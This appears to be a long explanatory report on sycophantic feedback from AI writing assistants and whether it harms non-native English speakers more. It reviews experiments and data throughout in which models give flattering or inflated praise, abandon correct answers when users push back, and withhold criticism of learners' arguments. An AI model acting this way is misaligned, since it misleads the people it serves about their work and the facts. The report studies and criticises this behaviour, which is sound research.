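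All four versions did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, but their accuracy differed widely when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer to 81.9% of questions, the ordinary one to 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one to 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one to 8.7%.

Two hundred people then each discussed political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lower than each of the others for respect and satisfaction. On a five-point scale, its average for respect was 3.66, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It was also rated lower for trust than the ordinary version (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures, perhaps because the ordinary one was already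 quite agreeable.

A separate group of 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the assistant and made the changes themselves. Those who used the objective version added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic version. This was the only clear difference in how much people revised. A broader measure of how much the text had changed showed no significant effect.

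GPT-5.6-Sol graded the emails from 0 to 5 without information on which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by an average of 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the ordinary one, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic one and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After allowing for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the final emails.

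This is a reason not to assume that honest feedback always leads to a better text, or that a writer who adds more has improved more. It is also a reason not to judge an assistant by its users' approval, because people gave lower ratings to the version that best resisted pressure to endorse a wrong answer. However, they may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy. That version was instructed to be direct and to skip unnecessary praise, so it differed in tone as well as in how readily it agreed.

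The email result doesn't show that sycophantic feedback is harmless. The confidence interval for the difference between the objective and ordinary versions ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points. An advantage of 0.18 would be more than half the average improvement, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit. The researchers also told every version to point out problems with grammar, clarity and missing information, which may have made the sycophantic ones more candid than usual. About 86% of the writers had English as their language, and 64% called their written English advanced, so many could probably have improved a short complaint without much help. Naveed and Fain didn't ask the writers how good they thought their emails were, so the experiment can't show whether sycophantic feedback left anyone with a false idea of their own writing.

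## Whether sycophantic feedback harms non-native speakers more

Naveed and Fain's email experiment found no significant harm to the final emails, but most of its writers were native English speakers. The argument that sycophantic feedback does more harm to people who learned English later is plausible and rests on four premises.

- Exposure. Assistants give non-native speakers more distorted feedback, meaning more inflated praise or less substantive criticism.
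- Detection. Non-native speakers are less likely to notice the distortion.
- Correction. They have fewer other people who could put them right.
- Stakes. A mistake that nobody catches costs them more.

The premises combine roughly like this:

expected harm = share of feedback that is distorted × share of that which the writer misses × share of that which nobody else corrects × cost of each mistake

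Sycophantic feedback can therefore harm non-native speakers more even if assistants are no more sycophantic toward them. Suppose an assistant distorts 20% of its feedback to everyone. If a native speaker misses half of the distortions and other people correct half of those she misses, 5% of the feedback leaves her with a false idea of her text. If a non-native speaker misses 70% and other people correct only 30% of those, 9.8% does, almost twice as much. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for either group.

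No published experiment seems to have given native and non-native speakers the same sycophantic feedback and compared what they did with it. The closest comparison involves students who commented on one another's work without AI. *Using Sentiment Analysis to Investigate Peer Feedback* (Exline, Duffin and colleagues, 2025) covers online computing courses at an American university. A program rated each sentence of the comments as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers averaged the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. Comments to the 287 native speakers averaged 0.461 and comments to the 187 non-native speakers averaged 0.441, so classmates were, if anything, slightly less positive towards the non-native speakers. However, the analysis didn't account for the quality of the work, and the program's ratings matched those of human raters on only about 70% of test sentences. Nearly all the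 non-native speakers also described themselves as fully fluent.

### Feedback on identical essays

The best evidence on exposure to sycophantic feedback comes from an experiment that varied only the information about the writer in the prompt. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave four models 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders and asked for comments to help the student revise. Half of the essays discussed compulsory community service, and the other half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars was natural. For some runs, the researchers added a sentence about the student, such as one saying that the student had an "English language learner designation", which American schools give to pupils still learning English. They then looked for words that became significantly more or less common in the comments.

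The table shows some of these words. The baseline is feedback to a student without any label for English learners, and feedback to a student described as White for the two racial labels.

| Label | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | *spelling, vocabulary, verb, correct, mistake* | *evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument, strong* |
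| Black | *great, excellent, powerful, experience* | *evidence, claim, unclear, spelling, grammar* |
| Hispanic | *family, cultural, English, vocabulary, polished* | *evidence, claim, argument, reasoning, error* |

In their abstract, Tan and colleagues include language among the labels that often brought extra praise, but their detailed results don't support this for English learners. None of the 20 most distinctive words in the feedback to English learners is a compliment, and the word *strong* became rarer. The paper's list of groups that received more praise and less criticism includes Black, Hispanic and Asian students, but not English learners.

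The main distortion for English learners was therefore feedback withholding, meaning that they received fewer comments on their evidence and reasoning than another writer of the same essay would have. A learner also got more corrections than anyone else would have, so this hardly looks like an attempt to please her, but it can mislead her much as flattery would. If she receives ten notes on spelling and none on her evidence, she may conclude that her argument is sound.

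Some shift towards feedback on language is reasonable, since a learner may need an explanation of a rule that a native speaker has merely forgotten to apply. But the essays were identical, so those with the label had no more spelling mistakes than those without it. Research on correction also gives little reason to expect that marking every error will improve the learner's next essay. She may have received corrections that teach her little instead of comments she could use.

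Excluding function words and words about the topic, the 20 words most typical of feedback to English learners made up 4.9% of ordinary comments and about 8.7% of comments written with the label. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked these words for being more common with the label. They also counted words rather than criticisms, so the results don't measure how many weaknesses in the arguments went unmentioned. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 3, all now old.

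The model also has to identify the writer as a learner. Stated labels often had about ten times the effect of the students' real characteristics, which a model could only infer from the essay. A label may come from school software that passes on a pupil's records, a chatbot's memory of an earlier conversation, or a user who begins with "English is not my first language." Non-native speakers without such a label may see little of this effect.

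Style alone seems to matter less. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a model rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference, once with features typical of native writers and once with those typical of non-native writers. Six models then reviewed both versions. GPT-5.5 gave the native-style version a higher score for 17% of papers, the non-native-style version a higher score for 14%, and both the same score for the rest. None of the six models showed a significant preference for either style. The test could detect such a preference, because when the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it favoured the native-style versions almost seven times as often as the non-native ones.

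How sure the writer sounded made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a confidently worded version above a cautious version of the same research for 40% of papers and below it for 6%. Exline and colleagues cite a study in which students at an American university used fewer hedges in peer reviews than students elsewhere. If non-native writers do sound less sure of themselves, this bias would lead to harsher reviews of their work, not more flattering ones.

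The rewritten papers contained no grammatical errors, so they resemble the work of an accomplished non-native writer more than a beginner's. Zhou and colleagues found that answer quality falls somewhat when a prompt is less fluent, so beginners may well get worse answers, though not necessarily more flattering ones.

### Feedback in another language

A learner can also discuss her draft in her first language, and models may be more agreeable in some languages than in others. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three older models in six languages on 353 opinions about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change. The table shows how many opinions each model agreed with.

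| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |

All three models agreed more often in Arabic than in English, but two of them agreed less often in Portuguese. It isn't clear that the agreement was sycophantic. Each prompt began with "One of my friends thinks", so the user hadn't stated her own view, and many of the opinions have no correct answer. When a model agreed with an opinion only in Arabic, the opinion was usually against abortion or feminism. This suggests that the models had learned different attitudes from Arabic texts, not that they would agree with anything an Arabic speaker said.

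Questions with correct answers make a better test, but a model may change its answer because it never knew the right one. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, then challenged the answers, for instance by saying that most people disagreed. They counted a change as true sycophancy only if the model's first answer had been correct. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer to the 100 questions about common misconceptions.

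| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51.3% | 64.3% | 25.6% |
| Spanish | 45.7% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| French | 46.5% | 45.9% | 23.8% |
| Russian | 52.6% | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Chinese | 48.1% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Japanese | 47.3% | 10.4% | 23.0% |

These figures show no consistent disadvantage outside English. Qwen gave way most in English, the language in which it answered the most questions correctly, and least in Japanese, where it answered the fewest correctly. GPT-5.4 mini also gave way most in English on these questions, but on the other 100, which covered academic subjects, it gave way more often in Japanese (29.8%) than in English (25.3%). With so few questions per language, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

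Llama changed its answer more often than the other models, but mostly when its first answer had been wrong. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of changes from a wrong answer led to the right one. Counting every change as sycophancy would therefore exaggerate the harm.

Pokharel and Agrawal also tested four ways to make models hold on to correct answers. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced true sycophancy by 13 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Asking it to translate the question into English, reason in English and answer in the original language reduced it by 16 to 34 points. A plain instruction to put accuracy before agreement helped Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini but had little effect on Llama. Asking the models to answer as though they were assessing a third party made Llama up to 14 points worse. Since reasoning step by step worked almost as well as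 reasoning in English, the reasoning probably mattered more than the language.

All six languages in that study have plenty of training text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models in 38 languages and found higher rates of sycophancy in languages where training text was scarce. Qwen 2.5, for example, favoured agreeing with the user in 26.3% of cases in well-covered languages such as Spanish, and in 45.2% in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which are almost absent from the usual training data.

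Part of this increase may be due to the models' poor grasp of some languages. The researchers gave each model two ready-made answers, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and calculated which the model rated as more probable. A model that barely understands Khmer might choose almost at random, and so favor the agreeing answer about 50% of the time. Guessing can't explain all the results, though, because several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in some of these languages.

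The content of a request may also matter. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, especially when users asked for advice. But when one model received literal translations instead of prompts adapted to Indian culture, it was about as sycophantic as in English.

A Khmer speaker who asks a small model for advice in Khmer may have more reason to distrust its agreement than an English speaker does, but she may face no extra risk when she writes to it in English. None of these studies tested feedback on writing, so they offer only indirect evidence about how the model would respond to an essay of hers.

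### Whether learners notice

Learners may not recognise polite criticism. *Sugaring the pill* (Hyland and Hyland, 2001) examines how teachers use praise and criticism in written feedback. It accepts that softening a criticism can help the relationship between teacher and student, but warns that the student may misunderstand the criticism. There is the same risk when an assistant hints that the student with the library essay "could perhaps think about whether the ending fits", because she may take the words literally and think she has a choice.

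There isn't enough evidence on how well learners understand such hedges to support the argument. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite work by Hyland and Milton showing that native and non-native writers differ in the range and precision of the words they use to express doubt and certainty. Someone who can't choose confidently between *may* and *might well* could also miss the difference when an assistant uses them, but these findings about writing don't prove that learners misread hedges.

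A non-native speaker who tells an assistant she is learning English may be less likely to mistake criticism for an optional suggestion. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the English-learner label made *consider* less common and *should* more common in the feedback, so the remaining criticism was harder to misread that way. She still couldn't tell what comments on her argument were missing. Neither could a native speaker, unless she found the weakness in the argument herself, and that ability doesn't depend on her first language.

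Native speakers aren't especially good at detecting sycophancy. The English speakers in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues rated sycophantic answers more highly and often thought the models were objective. If most people miss most flattery, non-native speakers can't do much worse. But they may have more trouble judging praise of their English, for the same reason they have trouble judging corrections to it.

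Reading in a second language might even offer some protection. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Keysar, Hayakawa and An reported that people's choices depended on whether a problem was framed as gains or losses when they read it in their first language, but not in a foreign one. They suggested that a foreign language gives people more emotional distance. A Korean student might therefore feel less flattered by "brilliant essay" than by the same compliment in Korean.

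In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts were the main thing that changed people's views, whereas emotional distance would help only if flattery worked mainly by making people feel good. A student who feels nothing when an assistant praises her transitions still doesn't learn that her ending contradicts her opening. Keysar and colleagues also studied decisions about risk, not compliments, so their result is only a reason to doubt that non-native speakers are always easier to mislead.

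### Who else reads the draft

Another reader can catch problems that the writer and the assistant both miss. Some non-native speakers have no such reader. In the 2021 survey of environmental scientists, Bangladeshi and Nepali researchers usually went without an editor. But a proofreader may correct the grammar and say nothing about a weak argument, and the survey doesn't show that native speakers have more people to criticise their ideas. A non-native speaker taking an English class has a teacher to mark her essays, so she may get more feedback than a native speaker who shows his job application to nobody.

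The other reader also has to be franker than the assistant, and teachers may hold back too. *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays* (Nishen and Kessels, 2022) reviews American experiments by Harber and colleagues in which people commented on an essay they believed was by a Black or a White student. The commenters were more positive about the content if they thought the student was Black, but no more lenient about the grammar. In one of these experiments, described in Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, 113 White teachers gave more positive feedback on a poorly written essay when they thought the writer belonged to a minority.

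Harber's explanation is that White readers worry about being or seeming prejudiced. Grammar has clear rules, so correcting it is unlikely to look like prejudice, whereas criticizing an argument might. In a Canadian experiment by Croft and Schmader, Indigenous students received about as much praise as White students but less criticism. In *Marked Pedagogies*, English learners likewise received less feedback on their ideas but no more praise. Models may have learned this pattern from human comments.

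Not every study supports this explanation. Nishen and Kessels asked 132 German student teachers to comment on essays by a student with a Turkish migration background and a student without one. Half thought the students would read their comments, and the rest wrote only for the researchers. Comments meant for students were more positive, but not especially so for the student with a migration background. The student teachers rated that student's essay more favourably even when only the researchers would see their views, so reluctance to criticise the student directly can't be the whole reason. In *Teachers’ dysfunctional feedback to students from immigrant and non-immigrant backgrounds*, a pilot study of 186 teachers, feedback mostly didn't depend on whether the student's name suggested an immigrant background.

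These experiments also concern ethnicity and migration rather than language. A student with a Turkish name may have spoken German all her life. The experiments show that human readers can inflate praise too, but not that teachers flatter people because they are non-native speakers.

A learner who asks other non-native speakers for feedback may also get a gentle verdict. In the American computing courses, non-native students wrote more positive comments than native students did (0.465 against 0.413 on the same scale from −1 to 1), even though the courses assigned work to reviewers at random. Positive comments can still contain useful criticism, so this doesn't show that the non-native students' reviews were less honest.

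Asking an assistant to check its own advice may not help much if the writer started with a poor answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items alone by their usefulness in imagined survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then submitted final versions. The researchers scored the rankings from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched experts' rankings. For each 0.1 drop in a participant's first score, the score of GPT-4o's advice tended to be about 0.05 lower. Participants also submitted worse final rankings when GPT-4o repeated more of their mistakes.

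After two rankings, some participants watched a video that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and ask for critical evaluation, while the others got only general advice about prompts. The training made GPT-4o less likely to place a wrong item at the same rank as the participant had, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong items GPT-4o repeated overall.

Koyuturk and colleagues recruited people in Australia, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and didn't compare native with non-native speakers. They also didn't control the quality of the first rankings, so participants who ranked badly may have explained their reasoning badly too. The researchers suggest that the model may have repeated some of the items because they were already in the conversation, not because it tended to please. The experiment still suggests a risk for people who ask about something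 they don't know well. A Korean chemist may start with an excellent answer about a reaction but a poor one about an English preposition. She may then get less independent advice about the preposition than someone who already had a good idea of the answer.

### The cost of a missed criticism

Poor English can have serious consequences for many non-native speakers, including the researchers in the 2021 survey whose papers journals had rejected because of it. However, current assistants correct grammar well, so a flattered writer is more likely to miss a weak argument than a wrong verb. A weak argument can get a native speaker's paper rejected too. The harm also depends on the text, since a learner's diary entry may have no consequences while a native speaker's grant application may decide whether she keeps her job.

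The claim that sycophantic feedback harms non-native speakers more is more convincing for those still learning the language. False praise for a mediocre essay deprives any writer of a chance to improve it, but a student who hears such praise about his English before an exam may also stop practising something he will soon have to do alone. The Turkish mathematics students' overconfidence makes this a realistic worry, but none of the trials with language learners isolated the effect of false praise.

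A teacher could reply that learners often think too little of their English and that generous praise keeps them writing. Suppose a learner gives her own essay 4 out of 10 when it deserves 6. If an assistant calls it an 8, she may settle on 6, the correct score. Low confidence can also hold people back. It may have done so for the researchers in the 2021 survey who avoided giving talks in English, though some of them may have judged their spoken English accurately rather than underrated it.

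The wrong kind of criticism can also discourage people. Treglia (2008) found that many students felt discouraged by instructions that didn't show trust in their ability to revise. In *Marked Pedagogies*, labeling the writer an English learner made such instructions more likely, because the feedback then contained more corrections and more uses of *should* but no more praise. That feedback would have served a learner who needed encouragement no better than one who needed a frank opinion of her argument.

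These are good reasons to encourage learners, but they don't justify inflated praise. If an assistant gives every essay an 8, it will help a learner who expected a 4, but one who expected a 9 for the same essay will still overrate it almost as much as before. Neither will have been given a reason to revise. The assistant could instead tell the student who wrote about the library that she can fix the contradiction by changing one paragraph, which would encourage her and still show her what was wrong.

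### A verdict on the four premises

The argument that sycophantic feedback does more harm to non-native speakers is most convincing for someone with limited English who has nobody else to ask and tells the assistant that she is a learner. The evidence doesn't yet support it for non-native speakers as a group.

The evidence partly supports the claim that non-native speakers are more exposed to sycophantic feedback. Older models gave supposed English learners less feedback on their ideas, but there is no good evidence that assistants praise non-native speakers more. Models also aren't consistently more sycophantic outside English, although speakers of languages with very little training text may be at greater risk.

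It is plausible, but untested, that non-native speakers are worse at detecting sycophantic feedback. They probably have more trouble recognizing softened criticism and judging praise of their English, but they may be as good as native speakers at spotting false praise of an argument in a field they know.

Some non-native speakers have few sources of correction besides an AI assistant, but others have more. A researcher without an editor has fewer chances to discover a mistake than a pupil whose teacher reads every draft, though the teacher may also be too kind to point it out.

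How much sycophantic feedback harms non-native speakers depends on the person and the text. The claim that it harms them more than native speakers is strongest for a learner who will soon have to write or speak without help, and weakest for a fluent professional whose work has the same readers as a native speaker's.

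## How assistants could give more honest feedback

The student with the library essay needs to know that its ending contradicts its beginning, whether or not flattery harms non-native speakers more than it harms native speakers. An assistant could tell her in a way that she understands and can act on. Some of the changes this would require are simple, but others would make the assistant slower or more annoying to use.

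### What makes feedback honest

Feedback is honest if it is accurate, covers what matters most, states the standard it applies and makes sense to its reader. Accuracy applies to praise as well as criticism, so an assistant that ignores a good paragraph to seem tough is also inaccurate. To cover what matters most, it needs to list only the faults that would change what the writer does next. The standard matters because "good for a B1 class" and "good enough for a journal" are different claims. Feedback must also be clear to its reader, because a student who mistakes a serious criticism for an optional suggestion is hardly better off than if the assistant had left it out.

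A blunt comment such as "This essay is weak" may not be true, and it doesn't tell the student what is wrong or whose standard the essay fails to meet. Harshness can also be sycophantic, since a model may criticise a text more because the user claims to dislike it. A learner who apologises for her "terrible English" may therefore get a worse verdict than her essay deserves. Tone also matters because people gave the more objective assistant lower ratings and may stop using one they find unpleasant.

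### Asking what the writer wants

An assistant could start by asking whether the user wants a finished text or wants to learn from the draft. A chemist with a paper to publish would choose the finished text, but a student with an exam next summer should probably choose to learn.

Questions take time, however. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, tells them to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and usually to attempt the task straight away. That works for a single preposition, which the assistant can correct before offering to explain the rule. It works less well for a whole essay, because a student who has seen the rewritten version can no longer try to fix her own draft first.

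Users may also not know what to ask for. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten university writing tutors, two of whom said that students often struggle to set a goal, or ask only for grammar correction when the draft needs something else. An assistant may get a more useful answer by asking about the task, for example "Will you have to write like this without help?" This is also safer than asking whether the user is a non-native speaker, because that label led older models to comment less on the writer's argument.

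### Separating ideas from language

To keep grammar errors from affecting its judgment of an argument, an assistant could assess the argument before correcting the grammar, or assess a copy with the errors removed. It could then report on ideas and language under separate headings, so that the only comment about evidence isn't lost among ten corrections for a missing "a" or "the".

Giving feedback under separate headings doesn't guarantee good comments under each. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (Zhu, Wang and Searsmith, 2025) followed ten graduate students as they wrote literature reviews. An AI reviewer and then classmates assessed their drafts against the same criteria, which covered analysis, application of ideas, communication and referencing. The students still relied on the AI mainly for surface edits and for meeting the criteria, and on classmates for developing their ideas. The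 AI always reviewed the drafts first, so classmates may have had fewer surface errors left to discuss. But the result suggests that writers who want their ideas tested should still look for a human reader.

An assistant can't always separate problems with language from problems with ideas. If the student with the library essay meant to write that the library should *not* close at midnight, a single missing word created the contradiction. The assistant can't tell whether she left out the word by accident or changed her mind, so it should ask her what she meant.

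### Corrections a learner can use

When correcting language, the assistant could make the smallest edit that fixes each error and explain why. In the essay about smoking, "at all the restaurants" needs only a different preposition and one word removed. Small edits are also less likely than a full rewrite to change the writer's voice or meaning. But the result may be correct but stiff, as the Japanese pupils' corrected diary entries often were. A writer who wants natural English could ask for a second version and compare the two.

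An explanation for each of thirty corrections would be too much to read. The evidence that correction helps is strongest when the correction focuses on one simple rule, so the assistant could correct every mistake but explain only the one that keeps recurring.

If the user wants to learn, the assistant can ask her to correct an error herself before correcting it for her, for example by underlining "in evening" and asking what is missing. The Chinese students who received such prompts as they wrote did slightly better on their own later than those who received comments after writing. But WriteAid's repeated hints annoyed weaker Korean pupils, who didn't know enough English to use them. Giving one hint, then the answer if the learner is stuck, would limit the frustration. If the user has to submit an application in an hour, the assistant should skip the hint and give the correction.

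### Making sure the writer understands

Assistants should state the main problem first, in plain words. "Your ending contradicts your beginning" is shorter than "You could perhaps think about whether the ending fits", and harder to misread. Weak evidence suggests that students like readable comments. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in an operating systems course compared feedback from large language models, smaller language models and people. About 61% preferred the smaller models' comments, which they also rated as more readable, while 24% preferred the human comments and 15% the large models'. But these were computer science students, not language learners, and their preferences don't show that they revised better. In a separate writing course, all seven students who answered preferred the comments of their instructor, who had spent a lot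 of time tailoring them.

Even plain English may be too hard for a beginner. The assistant could explain the problem in her first language and quote the English sentence she needs to change. She would lose some reading practice, and developers would have to check feedback quality in each language, because prompts tested across languages have given inconsistent results.

After a rewrite, the assistant should list any changes of meaning separately from the corrections. For the essay about smoking, it could point out that the student had written "I think" and that the new version claims universal agreement, then ask which she wants. She can check the list in her first language, in which she judges meaning best. The list would also help an author who has to declare what an assistant changed in her paper. However, the model may leave out changes of meaning that it failed to detect. A second model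 could compare the two versions, at some extra cost, but it might miss the same changes.

The assistant should also admit when it is unsure. OpenAI tells its models to do this whenever the doubt ought to affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would be costly. It ranks the possible outcomes in this order:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

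An assistant that hedges everything makes its feedback less useful whenever it is right. This is a particular problem for second-language readers because English uses the same words to express doubt and to be polite. "The ending might not fit" could mean that the assistant is unsure or that it is being kind. An assistant could keep *might* and *perhaps* for real doubt and say what it is unsure about: "This verb is wrong, but I don't know whether you mean the past or the future."

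Even with more honest feedback, users still need to check suggestions themselves. Students did this better when Tao and colleagues made them write down their reasons.

### Criticism with high standards

Clear criticism can still discourage a writer who suspects that the critic thinks little of her. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The mentor's dilemma*, studied this problem in the United States, where a Black student may wonder whether a White teacher's criticism reflects a stereotype. Black and White undergraduates received detailed and largely negative comments on an essay from a White reviewer. When the criticism came alone, Black students rated the reviewer as more biased than White students did, and felt less motivated. General praise before the criticism didn't help. Black students responded as positively as White students when the reviewer invoked high standards and assured them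 that they could meet them. In a second experiment, invoking high standards without the assurance was not enough. Psychologists call the combination "wise feedback".

Those experiments measured what students felt straight after reading the comments. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested whether wise feedback changed what pupils did. Forty-four American seventh-graders, half of them Black and half White, wrote about a personal hero, and their teachers criticised the drafts as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting to each draft. One said the comments were there "because I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them", and the other said they were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers didn't know which pupil had which note.

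| | Revised after the wise note | Revised after the neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils | 64% | 27% |
| White pupils | 82% | 64% |

Only the difference among Black pupils was statistically significant. After adjustments for the first draft, the teacher and gender, it grew to 71% against 17%. Each percentage is based on about 11 pupils, so one pupil more or less changes it by nine points, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also didn't establish that the note worked better for Black pupils than for White ones. In a second experiment, wise feedback improved the quality of the final drafts.

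*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tried to repeat the result by randomly assigning 94 undergraduates to receive a wise message or a neutral one, but did not find the earlier benefits. These students already trusted their university and instructors, so there may have been little mistrust for the message to remove. The effect in the small school study may also have been partly luck.

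These experiments concerned race and human teachers, so they are only indirect evidence about language learners and assistants. A learner may well suspect a teacher of looking down on her English, but it is less clear that she would suspect a chatbot. The assurance also has to be believable. Yeager and colleagues left out pupils with very high grades because the note might have seemed odd to them, and pupils with very low grades because it might have seemed insincere. Glessmer (2023), who writes about university teaching, warns against simply adding a standard paragraph about high expectations to all feedback.

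An assistant that has read one draft has little basis for saying "I know you can do it", and a user who sees the phrase under every essay will soon ignore it. The assistant would be more credible if it pointed to something the writer has already done, such as a paragraph with a clear example, and asked her to do the same elsewhere. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats wise feedback as more than a note. It describes a five-hour training programme in which teachers survey their students about criticism and discuss its purpose in class. The main trial, with 36 teachers, measured the teachers' confidence and understanding, not their students' writing.

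### Two systems built to help people learn

*ChatLearn* (Qin, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these ideas to conversation. The study paired 43 Mandarin speakers with native English speakers for about an hour of typed chat about social media. All the Mandarin speakers could write partly or wholly in Chinese and get an English translation. For 22 of them, the system also turned the gaps in their English into learning material.

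If someone typed an English sentence with the word for "cuisines" in Chinese, ChatLearn underlined *cuisines* in the translation and linked it to the Chinese word. Users could select an unfamiliar word in their partner's message and read an explanation in Chinese with an example in English. When the conversation returned to something similar, a card showed the expression again in its original sentence.

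In a three-minute test immediately afterwards, ChatLearn users recalled an average of 3.9 new expressions, against 2.0 for people who had only translation (*d* = 1.21). But they sent fewer messages (35 against 49) and felt they had expressed themselves less clearly (5.3 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale). Their partners' ratings of the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups.

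Interviews suggest one reason for the lower clarity ratings. People with plain translation tended to send whatever it produced, while some ChatLearn users checked the English first and worried about mistakes. They may therefore have judged their messages more accurately rather than written less clearly. The test measured only what people remembered within minutes, not whether they could use it in a new text weeks later. ChatLearn users also got all the extra features at once, so the test can't show whether the explanations in Chinese made the difference.

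After interviewing the tutors, Liu and colleagues built Writor, a prototype that comments on drafts without rewriting them. It follows the same principle as one of those tutors, who never gave a student more than four words in a row because students would seize on any good sentence they heard.

One feedback tool begins by asking writers about their task, their readers and what they want to improve, then suggests five goals, which they can accept or replace. It finds sentences relevant to the chosen goals and attaches up to five criticisms and three specific compliments. Each criticism ends with a question and may describe a reader's reaction or give an example on a different topic. Writers can argue with any comment in a chat or ask for an example from their own draft. The researchers checked 60 of the criticisms and found that about 98% were accurate and 97% contained no text that writers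 could copy into their drafts.

Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers then tried Writor, some of them on their own writing. They rated its balance of praise and criticism 3.84 out of 5, but its overall helpfulness only 3.00. Some found the comments too general and others too specific. One tutor liked Writor's compliments because ChatGPT always suggested changes, even when the text no longer needed any. Overall, the experts thought Writor's feedback was better than other AI tools' but worse than a tutor's or an instructor's, though they were relying on their general impressions of those alternatives and not comparing comments on the same draft.

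The review didn't measure whether students wrote better after using Writor, and it didn't focus on language learners. Writor's questions may suit a C1 student with a muddled argument, but an A2 pupil might not understand them, or might know the answer and be unable to write it in English.

### A flattering comment rewritten

The library essay shows how the design choices fit together. Suppose the student tells the assistant she wants to learn and asks whether the essay is ready to hand in. The left column gives a flattering answer, and the middle column gives an honest replacement for each sentence. The details about evening jobs and the missing article are new.

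| Flattering comment | Honest comment | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "What a fantastic essay!" | "It isn't ready to hand in yet, because the beginning and the ending disagree." | She asked a question, and this answers it. The main problem comes first. |
| "You could perhaps think about whether the ending fits." | "You start by asking for the library to stay open all night. You end by asking it to close at midnight. Which do you mean?" | She can check this against her own text. The assistant asks because it doesn't know which she intended. |
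| "Your arguments are so persuasive!" | "The students with evening jobs are a good reason for longer hours. Keep that example." | The praise is specific, and she can use the same technique again. |
| "Your English is excellent." | "Your grammar is mostly correct. What word is missing from 'in evening'?" | Language gets its own verdict, and she can attempt the repair herself. |
| "You'll get a top mark!" | "I can't predict your mark without your teacher's marking guide." | The assistant admits what it doesn't know and points to the standard that counts. |
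| "Great job!" | "You can fix the main problem by changing one paragraph." | This encourages her with a fact about the essay. |

The honest version takes longer to read and will probably please her less. If she found it hard to follow, the assistant could give the second comment in her first language. If she had asked for a finished text, the assistant could correct "in evening" itself instead of giving her a hint, but it would still have to ask which closing time she wanted. If it chose one for her, the contradiction would be gone, but she might end up arguing for something she doesn't believe.

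### What developers publish and test

OpenAI's rules already forbid much of what is wrong with flattering feedback. In the April 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI bans white lies and wants its models to respond to a request for criticism as a "firm sounding board" would, "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning the syllable count breaks the rule, so the rule bans withholding feedback as well as excessive praise.

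The reply that OpenAI approves would still be a poor model for giving feedback to language learners. It opens with several compliments, introduces its advice with "If I were to suggest anything, it might be", and calls the departure from the syllable pattern "perfectly fine" before suggesting that the user experiment with it. An intermediate (B1) learner might miss the criticism that a fluent reader will find. OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec in October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes the principles for users aged 13 to 17 that it added in December.

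OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes firm rules from defaults that users can override, for instance by asking to be roasted. Writers can therefore ask for harsher comments if they suspect flattery, but they have no reason to ask if they believe the compliments.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and caring. It wants Claude to be tactful without giving up honesty, and counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a failure of honesty.

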